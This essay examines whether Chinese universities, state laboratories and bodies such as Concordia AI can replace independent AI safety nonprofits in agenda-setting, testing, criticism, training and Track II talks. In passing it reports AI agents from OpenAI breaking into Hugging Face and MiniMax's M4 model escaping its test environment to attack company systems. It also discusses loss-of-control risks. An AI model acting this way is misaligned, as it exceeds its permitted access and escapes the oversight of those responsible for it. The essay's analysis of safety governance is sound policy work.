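# Can Chinese Universities and State Institutes Do the Work of Independent AI Safety Nonprofits?

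## What safety nonprofits do and who does safety work in China

An AI safety nonprofit works on the risks of artificial intelligence and is not owned or directed by a government or an AI developer. Most of the well-known ones are in the United States and Britain. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm through AI-aided weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. China has frontier developers and a growing research literature on the same dangers, but very few such nonprofits. Universities, state laboratories and bodies under government ministries do most of the safety work there. Whether they can replace nonprofits depends on what nonprofits produce and how independent those nonprofits are.

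### Five functions

Western safety nonprofits set the risk agenda, test models, publicly criticise developers, train people, and hold unofficial talks with foreign experts.

Setting the agenda means getting governments and companies to feel obliged to discuss a risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, signed by well-known figures, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the participation of senior Chinese figures in the statement, and in the British government's AI Safety Summit that year, with making AI safety a legitimate policy topic in China, though one that ranked below economic growth.

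METR, a research nonprofit in California, is the usual example of a nonprofit that does testing. It examines what frontier models can do, publishes the results, and proposes how companies should act on such results. One of its proposals is the "responsible scaling policy", a company's commitment to keep its safeguards ahead of its models' abilities. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of state-linked safety bodies in China, notes that a slide by the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory looks much like METR's graphic on these policies. Testing like METR's often needs pre-deployment access, a developer's permission for an outsider to examine a model before release.

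Public criticism is cheaper to produce and harder to measure. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than fifty organisations whose founders include a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against "a handful of corporations" that it says decide the course of AI without any challenge to their profits. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* names AI investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who are paying for a political fund to influence elections. According to Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the safety movement is paying for professional reporters to cover AI.

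The best-known training programme is MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars), which places people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Kristy Loke, a research fellow there, studies Chinese AI governance and wrote part of Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a set of reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts of different countries "Track II", to distinguish them from talks between governments. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) lists five sessions since October 2023, in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The scientists issue joint statements and presumably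 make contacts in each other's countries.

A substitute here means any institution that has the same effect as a nonprofit would, whatever its legal form. Some of the five jobs need more independence than others. A state university can train a good interpretability researcher under close official supervision, but a body that cannot publish anything unwelcome to developers cannot criticise them, however good its staff.

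### Independence from developers and from the state

Independence here means the freedom to choose questions and publish unwelcome answers. People in Western debates tend to think of independence from AI companies, while outsiders who write about China tend to think of independence from the government. Each kind has four parts, and an organisation can have a lot of one kind and none of the other.

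| | From developers | From the state |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Can a developer cut the budget? | Can a ministry or city government cut it? |
| Appointments | Does a developer choose or remove the head? | Do officials, or a ruling party, choose or remove the head? |
| Choice of questions | Can the staff study a risk that developers would rather leave alone? | Can the staff study a risk that officials would rather leave alone? |
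| Freedom to publish | Can a bad result about a named model appear without the company's consent? | Can a result that embarrasses the government appear without an official's consent? |

Western organisations are less independent on this grid than one might expect. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, is one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, an American foundation. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan concludes that the money for outside scrutiny will come to rise and fall with the market value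 of the companies being scrutinised.

Redwood's reliance on donors who hold AI shares is a weakness, but it does not give AI companies control over Redwood. A fall in share prices would hurt Redwood whatever it had published, whereas a company that pays its critic directly can punish a particular report. Donors who hold AI shares may still prefer gentle critics, without anyone needing to say so. Redwood's dependence on companies for access is probably a bigger problem. OpenAI chose to invite Redwood in, and a company that opens its records to outsiders can also decide which records they see and on what terms.

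Universities supply much of the field's expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that informs governments, lists people from Berkeley, Oxford and Maastricht alongside staff of nonprofits such as Apollo Research. When a university laboratory takes grants from a developer, the university still appoints the professor, and with tenure neither a company nor a minister can easily remove them, so appointments are strong on both sides of the grid. The grant mostly affects the choice of questions. The professor may study anything, but doctoral students and computing time go to the work the sponsor funds, and the sponsor may ask to see a paper before it is published. If the laboratory also relies on public research grants, the state has similar influence over it.

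The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and several other countries have similar bodies. Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, define AI safety institutes as government-backed technical institutions that focus on the safety of advanced AI, and date the first ones, the American and the British, to autumn 2023. The British institute depends entirely on the state for its money and appointments. Ministers also have the final say over what it works on, and in 2025 they changed its name from Safety Institute to Security Institute. Yet it publishes evaluations of frontier models, and no developer owns it or picks its head. In the section on safety testing in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo names it together with METR and Apollo Research as a model of trusted, independent evaluation, by which he can only mean independent of developers.

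Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises discussions in which participants broadly agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes.

No Western body is fully independent, so it would be unfair to require that of Chinese institutions. But the three Western cases depend on different people and organizations. A minister who silences the government's institute has no control over Redwood's grant, and a company that stops paying a professor cannot dismiss the civil servants who test its model. Chinese institutions overlap much more in whom they depend on, and that is mostly the same authority.

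### The Chinese institutions

Of the 28 Chinese safety research groups that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation described below, considers important, 20 are at universities. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Concordia AI's count of 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* quotes a finding by Georgetown University researchers that China's Communist Party "exercises extensive control over university administration, staffing, and research priorities". This difference from Western universities bears directly on the grid because it affects appointments and the choice of research questions. State bodies have a similar arrangement. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that real political power lies with the Party, which works through direct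 reporting lines or through Party committees inside each organisation. This evidence doesn't show how often the Party interferes with safety research, and several of the scientists below have spoken publicly for years about AI as an extreme danger.

Tsinghua University in Beijing houses and supervises several of the relevant institutes. The Institute for AI International Governance, founded in 2020, does policy research under Xue Lan, with former vice foreign minister Fu Ying as honorary president. The Center for International Security and Strategy shares some of its people and runs Track II talks with the Brookings Institution. Both work on policy and build no models. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, heads a third, the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. Elmgren and Guest call him arguably China's most respected computer scientist, and he has long urged Chinese audiences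 to take AI safety seriously as a technical problem.

**Shanghai AI Laboratory** gets its money from the Shanghai city government and possibly the central government. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded the computer vision company SenseTime; Zhou Bowen, who spent many years at IBM, succeeded him. The laboratory builds the InternLM family of open-weight models. Anyone can download their trained parameters, and no one can undo the release. It also runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for comparing models, and co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's count. Triolo notes that it is at once a developer, a state-supported institute, a commercial operation and a potential judge of its competitors.

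**The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence** (BAAI) has a similar double role. The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund it, and it both trains large models and evaluates other developers' models. It organises one of China's main AI conferences, which had a separate forum on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, and it co-hosted the Beijing session of the International Dialogues.

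**The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance** is part of Beijing's municipal effort. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has directed it since 2024. Its known work includes risk research and safety benchmarks, but no model-building. The institute abbreviates its English name to Beijing-AISI, which Elmgren and Guest interpret as a fairly open bid to gain national status, in competition with a body set up by the Shanghai government.

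The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (**CAICT**) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has evaluated AI systems for companies since 2018 and builds no frontier models of its own. But it has close ties to the industry. It leads an alliance of AI companies and research bodies that had more than 500 members in 2021, and it co-founded a centre with Shanghai AI Laboratory to promote the development of large models. Its parent ministry leads efforts to put AI to industrial use.

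**TC260**, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes standards but does not build models or run a laboratory. It formally belongs to the national standards administration, but Sheehan places it under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main author and enforcer of binding AI rules and the country's chief online censorship office. Ng wrote in *AI Policy in China* in 2024 that developers must assess the safety of their own services before registering them, and that these assessments largely followed a TC260 document.

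Concordia AI (安远AI) is the nearest thing in China to a Western safety nonprofit. It calls itself a social enterprise, roughly a business with a public purpose, and it builds no models. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, its work in 2026 included an annual report on the state of the field, a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and a forum at the World AI Conference. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Kwan Yee Ng*, about a senior manager at Concordia, also lists Track II dialogues and dealings with the United Nations. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation went to San Francisco in October 2026 to brief OpenAI staff. Concordia also works with state bodies when that suits both sides. In 2024, it and CAICT collected examples of good practice in managing frontier risks.

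These seven institutions are not fully independent of one another. A new safety working group met for the first time in March 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory as its chair, with deputies from CAICT, the national centre for responding to cyberattacks, a police ministry research institute and a state centre that evaluates information technology security. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China abroad as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is also a network of existing institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* names Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT among its founding members, and Sheehan has heard that the association comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency.

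### Why independent organisations are few

Independent AI safety groups in China face legal and financial obstacles. Under China's Overseas NGO Law, a foreign nonprofit must either register a representative office or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, with the money for that activity passing through the partner's bank account. An organisation that does neither may not work in China or pay others to work there, so an American foundation cannot send a grant directly to a few researchers in Beijing as Coefficient Giving does in California. Chinese donors could in principle fill the gap. They gave an estimated 151 billion yuan in 2023, including 14.6 billion for scientific research, but the statistics have no category for AI safety, and companies gave more than three quarters of the total. Since 2023 the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the leadership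 of the Communist Party. EconoTimes, which reports these rules and figures, takes its interpretation from the writer Nick Corvino, who argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time posts, and that the rules favour work inside established institutions. His view is plausible and fits the count of 20 university groups out of 28, but it remains one writer's judgement because nobody has published figures on what independent groups receive. Organisations can also sell safety services, but they then depend on their customers, who are most likely to be developers.

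### The meaning of anquan

Mandarin has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". When a Chinese body is said to work on AI safety, the work may be what an English speaker would expect, such as research on models that deceive their users or help to make a pathogen, but it may also be protection against hackers, national security, public order, or the control of political content. Often it is several of these at once. BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval, has a category called "safety and values", which tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack and whether it "maliciously slanders" the Communist Party.

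The word "controllable" is similarly ambiguous. In Party documents, the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" has historically referred mostly to China's sovereign control over the technology. But when CAICT wrote in 2023 about AI models escaping control, it clearly also meant human control over AI, since it cited researchers' warnings that powerful models could surpass human intelligence and come to dominate the Earth.

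Observers disagree about how far the official meaning of "safety" has changed. Alvin Wang Graylin, who also reported from the 2026 World AI Conference, heard from contacts close to the regulators that the working definition was still security and information control. Triolo attended the same conference and saw the meaning begin to widen towards catastrophic risks. They may differ partly because Graylin relied on developers and people close to the regulators, while Triolo relied more on safety researchers. Sheehan's account lies somewhere between. He writes that for most of the past five years the CAC was concerned with what it calls "content security", but in the last two it and its subordinate bodies have added cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents, and a 2025 framework discusses the loss of human control at length. In September 2026, after the conference, Concordia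 AI's newsletter reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-aided biological risks. The same office still decides what Chinese chatbots may say about politics, and it uses the same word for that work.

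## Three answers to the question

Almost nobody has written directly about whether Chinese universities and state institutes can replace safety nonprofits. People have written instead about whether China has a proper AI safety institute, why Chinese society seems to object so little to AI, and whom American officials should talk to in Beijing. This work partly supports three answers: yes, no, and that the question matters less than it seems. Each answer also needs some premises that no author states.

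### Yes: a network does the work

Paul Triolo makes the best case for yes, although he was answering something narrower. For about two years foreign observers had been asking where China's AI safety institute was. After the World AI Conference of July 2026 he suggested, in his part of Graylin and colleagues' collection, that this may have been the wrong thing to ask. No single Chinese body does what the British institute does, but many bodies each do some of it. Turned into an answer about nonprofits, the argument runs like this:

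1. What counts in a substitute is its effect, not its legal form.
2. China's laboratories, university institutes, standards bodies and evaluators between them do the jobs that nonprofits do in the West.
3. The people who know best how to test frontier models are those who build them, and some of China's state institutes build them.
4. Experts in state-linked institutions have the ear of officials who can act, an advantage that most nonprofits lack.
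5. So Chinese universities and state institutes can do the nonprofits' work.

Triolo says explicitly that building models teaches people to test them. He comes close to saying that the network does the nonprofits' work when he writes that its members "collectively perform increasingly important functions", but he never says that they do all of that work. The remark about legal form is a reconstruction, and the evidence about officials comes from other writers.

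Triolo describes a division of labour between two cities. Shanghai AI Laboratory supplies the engineering, including a testing platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. In Beijing, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Zeng Yi's institute work out which risks to test for, including catastrophic ones. CAICT and TC260 provide the standards. Triolo thinks this arrangement is deliberate. China governs semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology in a similar way, through overlapping bodies that combine research with industrial policy, so a foreigner who looks for one independent agency will conclude that China has nothing.

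His argument about builders is more technical. Someone who only types questions into a public chatbot learns little about the model behind it. A thorough tester also wants checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different stages of its training, and activation data, which record what happens inside the model while it answers. The tester has to know how safety training changes a model's other abilities, and has to notice when the test questions were in the model's training data. An organisation picks up these skills by training its own large models, which few nonprofits could afford to do.

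Some Chinese academics have access to senior officials. The Carnegie Endowment counts Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan among the people who pushed hardest for a Chinese safety body, and describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) gives the fullest account of how such advisers influence policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has limited expertise in the technical and legal details of AI, so it asks outside experts for help. It may consult more than a hundred of them on a single regulation, and it asks some of them to draft parts of the text. A professor in a drafting group can therefore write a clause that a Western nonprofit would have to persuade a legislator to add.

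The claim about builders is weaker than it looks. METR, Apollo Research and the British institute, which Triolo himself cites as examples to follow, test frontier models well without training any. Building models gives a tester skill but not access to other developers' models. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the checkpoints of its own InternLM models, but these don't help it test anyone else's. When a developer releases an open-weight model, outside testers get some of the access they lacked, but by then a test comes too late.

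The experts' influence also has limits, as the origin of CnAISDA shows. In 2024 the United States was about to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, and foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese AI figures who cared about safety began to press the government for one. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy then competed to own it. The government settled on an association of existing bodies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that in 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The experts had access to officials but got much less than they had asked for. This often happens to nonprofits in Washington too, so it hardly refutes the case for yes, but access to officials is a poor measure of influence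 over them.

The weakest premise is that the network's members together do all the jobs. Triolo's account covers testing, standards, defining risks and contact with foreigners. It has very little about training people, though universities plainly do that, and nobody in it criticises a developer in public.

A network also has to pass its members' findings to someone whose job is to act on them, for example if a laboratory in Shanghai finds that a new model helps people make weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on how the two governments handle AI, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who understand frontier models lack the authority to make decisions, and those with that authority don't know how to evaluate a model. The briefing finds no body in Beijing with clear authority to evaluate frontier risk, and notes that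 CnAISDA does no testing as a network, although several of its members do.

The briefing finds the same gap in Washington, however, and METR has no authority over anyone either. But METR can publish its results, and a company then has to answer to customers, journalists and legislators who have read them. A Chinese tester without legal powers needs either the freedom to publish or an official who will reliably act on a private warning. Triolo's evidence doesn't show that the network has either.

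### No: some jobs consist in contradicting the powerful

The case for no starts from a different idea of what nonprofits are for.

1. Some of what safety nonprofits do consists in contradicting people with power: telling a company that its model is unsafe, or a government that its plans are.
2. Nobody can rely on a body to contradict whoever controls its money, its appointments and its permission to publish.
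3. At Chinese universities and state institutes the Party and the state largely control all of these, and they want Chinese AI to succeed.
4. Advice from inside such institutions does not amount to pressure, because the state can ignore it at no cost.
5. So Chinese universities and state institutes cannot do the jobs that require contradiction.

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, makes most of the second half of this argument in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026). She describes Chinese AI as above all a state-led initiative. In her account, experts may advise and citizens may complain online, but what they say does "not form independent centers of pressure" that could shape AI policy outside the state's own framework. She does not discuss safety nonprofits. The premises about contradiction and dependence are reconstructions, and her argument applies to nonprofits only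 if something like them is added.

She attributes this to the government's actions since 2012. It has suppressed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists, which left people without the means to turn private worry into public pressure. Her main example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, who objected in 2019 to facial recognition in the Beijing subway and later to a proposed national system of online identity. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her, even though Tsinghua is prestigious and houses several of the country's leading safety institutes.

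But Wang is writing about the AI debate in general, and mostly about surveillance, jobs, censorship and the ability to organise. She mentions loss of control near the beginning of her article as a reason for Washington and Beijing to cooperate, not as a subject that censors suppress. Lao was criticising the state and not a developer, so Lao's case doesn't show what would happen to a scholar who warned that AI might escape human control, a danger that Chinese regulators have themselves named. Wang also grants that the authorities tolerate some criticism, for instance of scams and lost jobs, especially when the critic presents it as a contribution to responsible governance.

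Triolo's own reservations about Shanghai AI Laboratory are better evidence for answering no on catastrophic risk. He notes that the lab is both a developer and a potential judge. He also finds little public evidence that it can legally demand unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affect what the regulators approve. In his panel talk at the conference, he stressed the need for independent third-party evaluators. By his account, China still has to turn its various strengths into independent evaluation that people will trust.

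The lack of legal power should not count for much in a comparison with METR, which has none either, but the conflict of interest should. A laboratory that competes with DeepSeek may have a motive to judge it harshly, but if both need the same government's goodwill, the laboratory may have a stronger motive to keep quiet.

The problem of dependence also exists outside China. The Asia Society briefing cites press reports that in June 2026 American officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, to pause publication of its evaluations. Such an order would not bind METR, which is an independent nonprofit. In April the White House had pushed out the center's new head after four days because he used to work for Anthropic.

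Still, the premise about dependence is too strong, and the best counterexample is Chinese. In September 2020 *Renwu*, a magazine that belongs to a state-owned publishing house, described how the algorithms of two delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and sometimes died. The article drew on sociologists at public institutions who had spent years surveying riders. It spread across social media, and the official press joined in. Within a year the CAC had included a clause to protect workers scheduled by algorithms in its draft rules, and advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason. So institutions that the state owns or funds publicly contradicted two companies that together held 98 per cent of the market, though around the same time police were detaining the leaders of riders' strikes.

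A narrower version of the premise holds. A body that depends on the state can contradict companies when the state allows it, but it can't choose when, and it can't safely contradict the state itself. Official backing may even make it a more formidable critic of developers than an independent nonprofit. Wang points out that Chinese founders know they rank below the state and behave accordingly, while OpenAI has no comparable reason to fear METR.

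It also matters how separate the developers are from the state. Alvin Wang Graylin reports, in the same collection as Triolo, that the state now owns part of DeepSeek and that the company's valuation rests partly on expected state support. Central and local governments are also seeking shares in start-ups, though firms with plans abroad often resist. A state institute that called a DeepSeek model dangerous would then be criticising its own funder's investment. If such stakes become more common, a body that depends on the state will be able to criticise fewer developers without also criticising the state.

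A state institute that called for slowing AI down would now be contradicting the foreign ministry. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". About ten months earlier Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had argued in an academic journal that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend the development of especially dangerous AI. According to a summary in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, he also rejected the idea of developing first and regulating later. This was bold for a state scholar, but he was asking for the state to gain a power, which is much safer than asking it to admit a mistake. Nobody has tested how far a state institute could go in the same direction now.

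### The question is secondary: the state decides

A third way of thinking about it accepts that China lacks something and doubts whether it matters.

1. The point of all five jobs is to change what developers do.
2. What developers do about catastrophic risk depends mostly on what their own government requires.
3. The Chinese state already makes developers register and test models before release, and it is adding extreme risks to the list.
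4. Experts help to write the rules, so the state can learn what to require without independent critics.
5. So it matters little whether China has safety nonprofits, or good substitutes for them.

The closest published view to this is Sheehan's, that the most important actions on AI safety will, at least for now, be those the United States and China each take at home. But he is comparing domestic action with international agreements, and he never says that nonprofits are unimportant. The conclusion above is not his, though the description of what the state does comes from him. The point about experts draws on him and on Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing.

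The Chinese state has the means. Companies at first had to give only fairly basic facts to the CAC's algorithm registry, which was set up under rules that took effect in 2022. After chatbots arrived in 2023, officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough. Sheehan describes this as turning a filing into something close to a licence, without any explicit change to the registration process. No Western nonprofit can hold back a model. Even the US government can only ask developers to submit their models for review, because the executive order of June 2026 makes it voluntary.

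The requirements are growing, too. Ethics rules issued in April 2026 require companies to submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm. They also require outside experts to review high-risk work, including systems with highly autonomous decision-making. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes how closely the reviews are tied to registration. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The previous version already covered the loss of human control, and a new working group at TC260 has been turning that version's list of risks into technical standards.

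Graylin's interviews add some support, though he may not have intended it. He found that Chinese frontier laboratories mostly treat safety as compliance. They follow the rules, find them burdensome, and have little interest in safety research beyond that. If developers do what the rules ask and not much more, then the rules make up nearly all of Chinese safety policy, and whoever shapes them has more influence than any critic.

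Experts do shape China's AI regulations. ChinAI (2026), the newsletter of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, summarises an interview in which Zhang Linghan discusses how experts influenced the changes to the 2023 measures on generative AI. In 2016, after a student died following bogus treatment that he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu, the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry. This was the earliest public call that Sheehan could find, and the regulations included a registry five years later.

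The weakness of this system is that it responds to problems that have already appeared. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Professor Zhang Linghan describes China's approach with some pride as fast, targeted at particular uses, and aimed at "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". The record supports her description. A face-swapped video spread online in February 2019, and by April a committee of the legislature had announced a ban on such fabrications. The rules on recommendation algorithms followed years of official anger at a news app, and the measures on generative AI followed the release of ChatGPT. This approach works very well for problems that become visible before they do much harm. But a catastrophe is hypothetical until it happens, so a government that waits to observe one will act too late to prevent it.

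This makes the premise about extreme risks the weak one, though it is weaker for some dangers than for others. AI-aided hacking causes many incidents short of disaster, and the CAC has broadened its focus to include it. Loss of control has caused fewer, and CAICT gave it medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report because it considered it unlikely in the near term. Accidents abroad may have the same effect as accidents at home. Chinese officials could read about the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, but it is hard to say whether they will write a binding rule because of a foreign company's accident.

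In the interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang Linghan also says that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For frontier AI, the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. The state therefore has strong power to intervene, but for the gravest risks it relies on developers to say when intervention is needed.

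Others doubt that the rules protect the public even against ordinary harms. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues that recent Chinese AI legislation offers the public little protection and serves largely to encourage and coordinate the industry. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that regulators in a one-party state are open to pressure from the central government, local officials and companies, so developers and their local allies can gradually persuade them to ignore violations. Zhang wrote before the recent additions, and the essay describes a possible future, but neither doubt depends on bad intentions in Beijing, since officials who want both growth and safety will tend to find growth easier to measure.

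Even if the state decides everything, somebody has to tell it what to require and whether its rules are working. Western nonprofits spend much of their effort on this. Their influence is important, though it may be fair to call it secondary because it mostly reaches developers through governments, in America as in China.

### Where the answers part ways

People who answer the question differently could agree on most of the facts so far, but they would still disagree about four things that evidence could in principle settle.

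One consideration is whether China's safety agenda depends on foreign nonprofits. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes recent Chinese safety papers as near one-to-one counterparts of Western work, and a foreign demand prompted the creation of CnAISDA. If Chinese institutions take up a danger only after foreigners have made it respectable, they depend on the organisations they are supposed to replace, and would do worse if those organisations vanished or missed something. Resemblance alone doesn't prove this dependence, because scientists who study similar models will run into similar problems. If a Chinese institution raised a catastrophic risk before anyone abroad had, and its own government responded, that would be strong evidence that Chinese institutions can do the nonprofits' work.

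Another question is whether testers with ties to the state or to a developer would publish bad results. The technical ability of Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT to run tests is not seriously in doubt. CAICT has rated some Chinese models as high-risk, but ChinAI notes that it keeps most of its reported results anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether a model that isn't named did well or had its bad result kept quiet. One damning report on a named model, from a tester whose funder owns part of the company that developed it, would strengthen the case for yes more than new benchmarks would.

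It is harder to say whether private advice can replace public criticism, because the evidence is mixed. Advisers who speak privately don't embarrass officials, so they keep getting invited. But the sociologists had studied delivery riders for years before *Renwu* published its article, and the clause came only after the outcry. Companies also use the same channels. In 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed replacing the term "deepfake" with "deep synthesis", which sounded less sinister, and in 2022 the CAC issued its rules on deepfakes under the new name. However, loss of control got into the national framework without any reported public outcry, so quiet expert work must sometimes be enough to get a risk written down, though getting a company to act on that risk at its own expense may take more.

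Finally, would developers behave differently if the gaps were filled? China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese releases. It looks as if nobody is shaming the companies into testing, although they may have run tests and kept the results private. Yet Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk and MiniMax withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the public version. MiniMax had found that M4 could break out of its test environment and attack the company's own systems. Perhaps officials pressed the two companies to act, perhaps the companies were following foreign practice,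 or perhaps the test results alarmed MiniMax's engineers. If the engineers' alarm was enough, a Chinese METR would have added little. If it took pressure from officials, we would still need to know who had alerted them to the risk.

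## Who puts catastrophic risk on China's agenda

Most of the people who alerted Chinese officials to the risk of an AI catastrophe were professors. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs their campaign from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents. Only a few scientists worried about this risk in the late 2010s, but by 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, had mentioned it in speeches. The professors set the agenda in the sense that the government now feels obliged to discuss the risk. They had a good deal of foreign help, though, and these discussions don't commit anyone to paying for prevention.

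### From a few scientists to the Party's plans

In 2019 Fu Ying, by then a former vice foreign minister, led the drafting of a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. Two years later the Ministry of Science and Technology published its "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence", written by an advisory committee under Xue Lan. The norms call for AI to be kept under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues consider this the first significant appearance of that concern in Chinese policy. It had little effect at first. The binding rules of 2021 to 2023 dealt with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and the officials behind them worried mainly about politically sensitive content.

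Events abroad made catastrophic risk a respectable subject in China in 2023. In May, leading Chinese academics and business figures, including Zeng Yi, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The British government then invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, despite considerable controversy. China signed the summit's declaration, which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. Unlike the individual signatures in May, this one committed the government, at least to the wording. Technical work was also growing in China. Chinese scientists wrote surveys of alignment, the study of how to keep AI systems to human intentions, and built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

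The Party took up the subject in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that set economic and social plans for the next five years. The plenum's decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in a passage on public safety that also covered pandemics and cybersecurity. The decision did not specify which AI risks the system was for. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu Province interpreted the goal more broadly in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. People worried about catastrophic risk could therefore cite the plenum's goal, although it did not commit the Party to addressing that risk.

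### Why professors carry the ideas

Andrew Yao's influence comes from his scientific reputation. Xi has publicly praised Yao's work, and Yao's undergraduate class at Tsinghua supplies talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Yao spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the same month as the plenum. He compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

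Xue Lan is more of a drafter. He chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms and led the writing of a paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good. He and Yao also joined Western scientists in writing a *Science* article that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Fu Ying brought diplomatic experience. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy, and in 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that advanced AI might lead to human extinction.

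Chinese academics help regulators draft rules and tell them about foreign debates. The Party's control of universities limits what professors can work on, but it probably also makes officials more willing to trust their advice. Professors can attend a foreign meeting or sign an alarming statement without binding the government, which can wait to see how others react. Tsinghua's professors are especially well placed to do this because the university has had close foreign ties since its founding. Xue is also dean of its Schwarzman Scholars programme, where about four in five students come from outside China.

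The most direct way for an expert to reach China's top leaders is to brief the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership. In April 2025 it held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject, with Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, as the invited expert. The official summary refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that Zheng warned at the conference of a loss of control through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves or their successors more capable. His Politburo briefing isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether he gave the same warning there.

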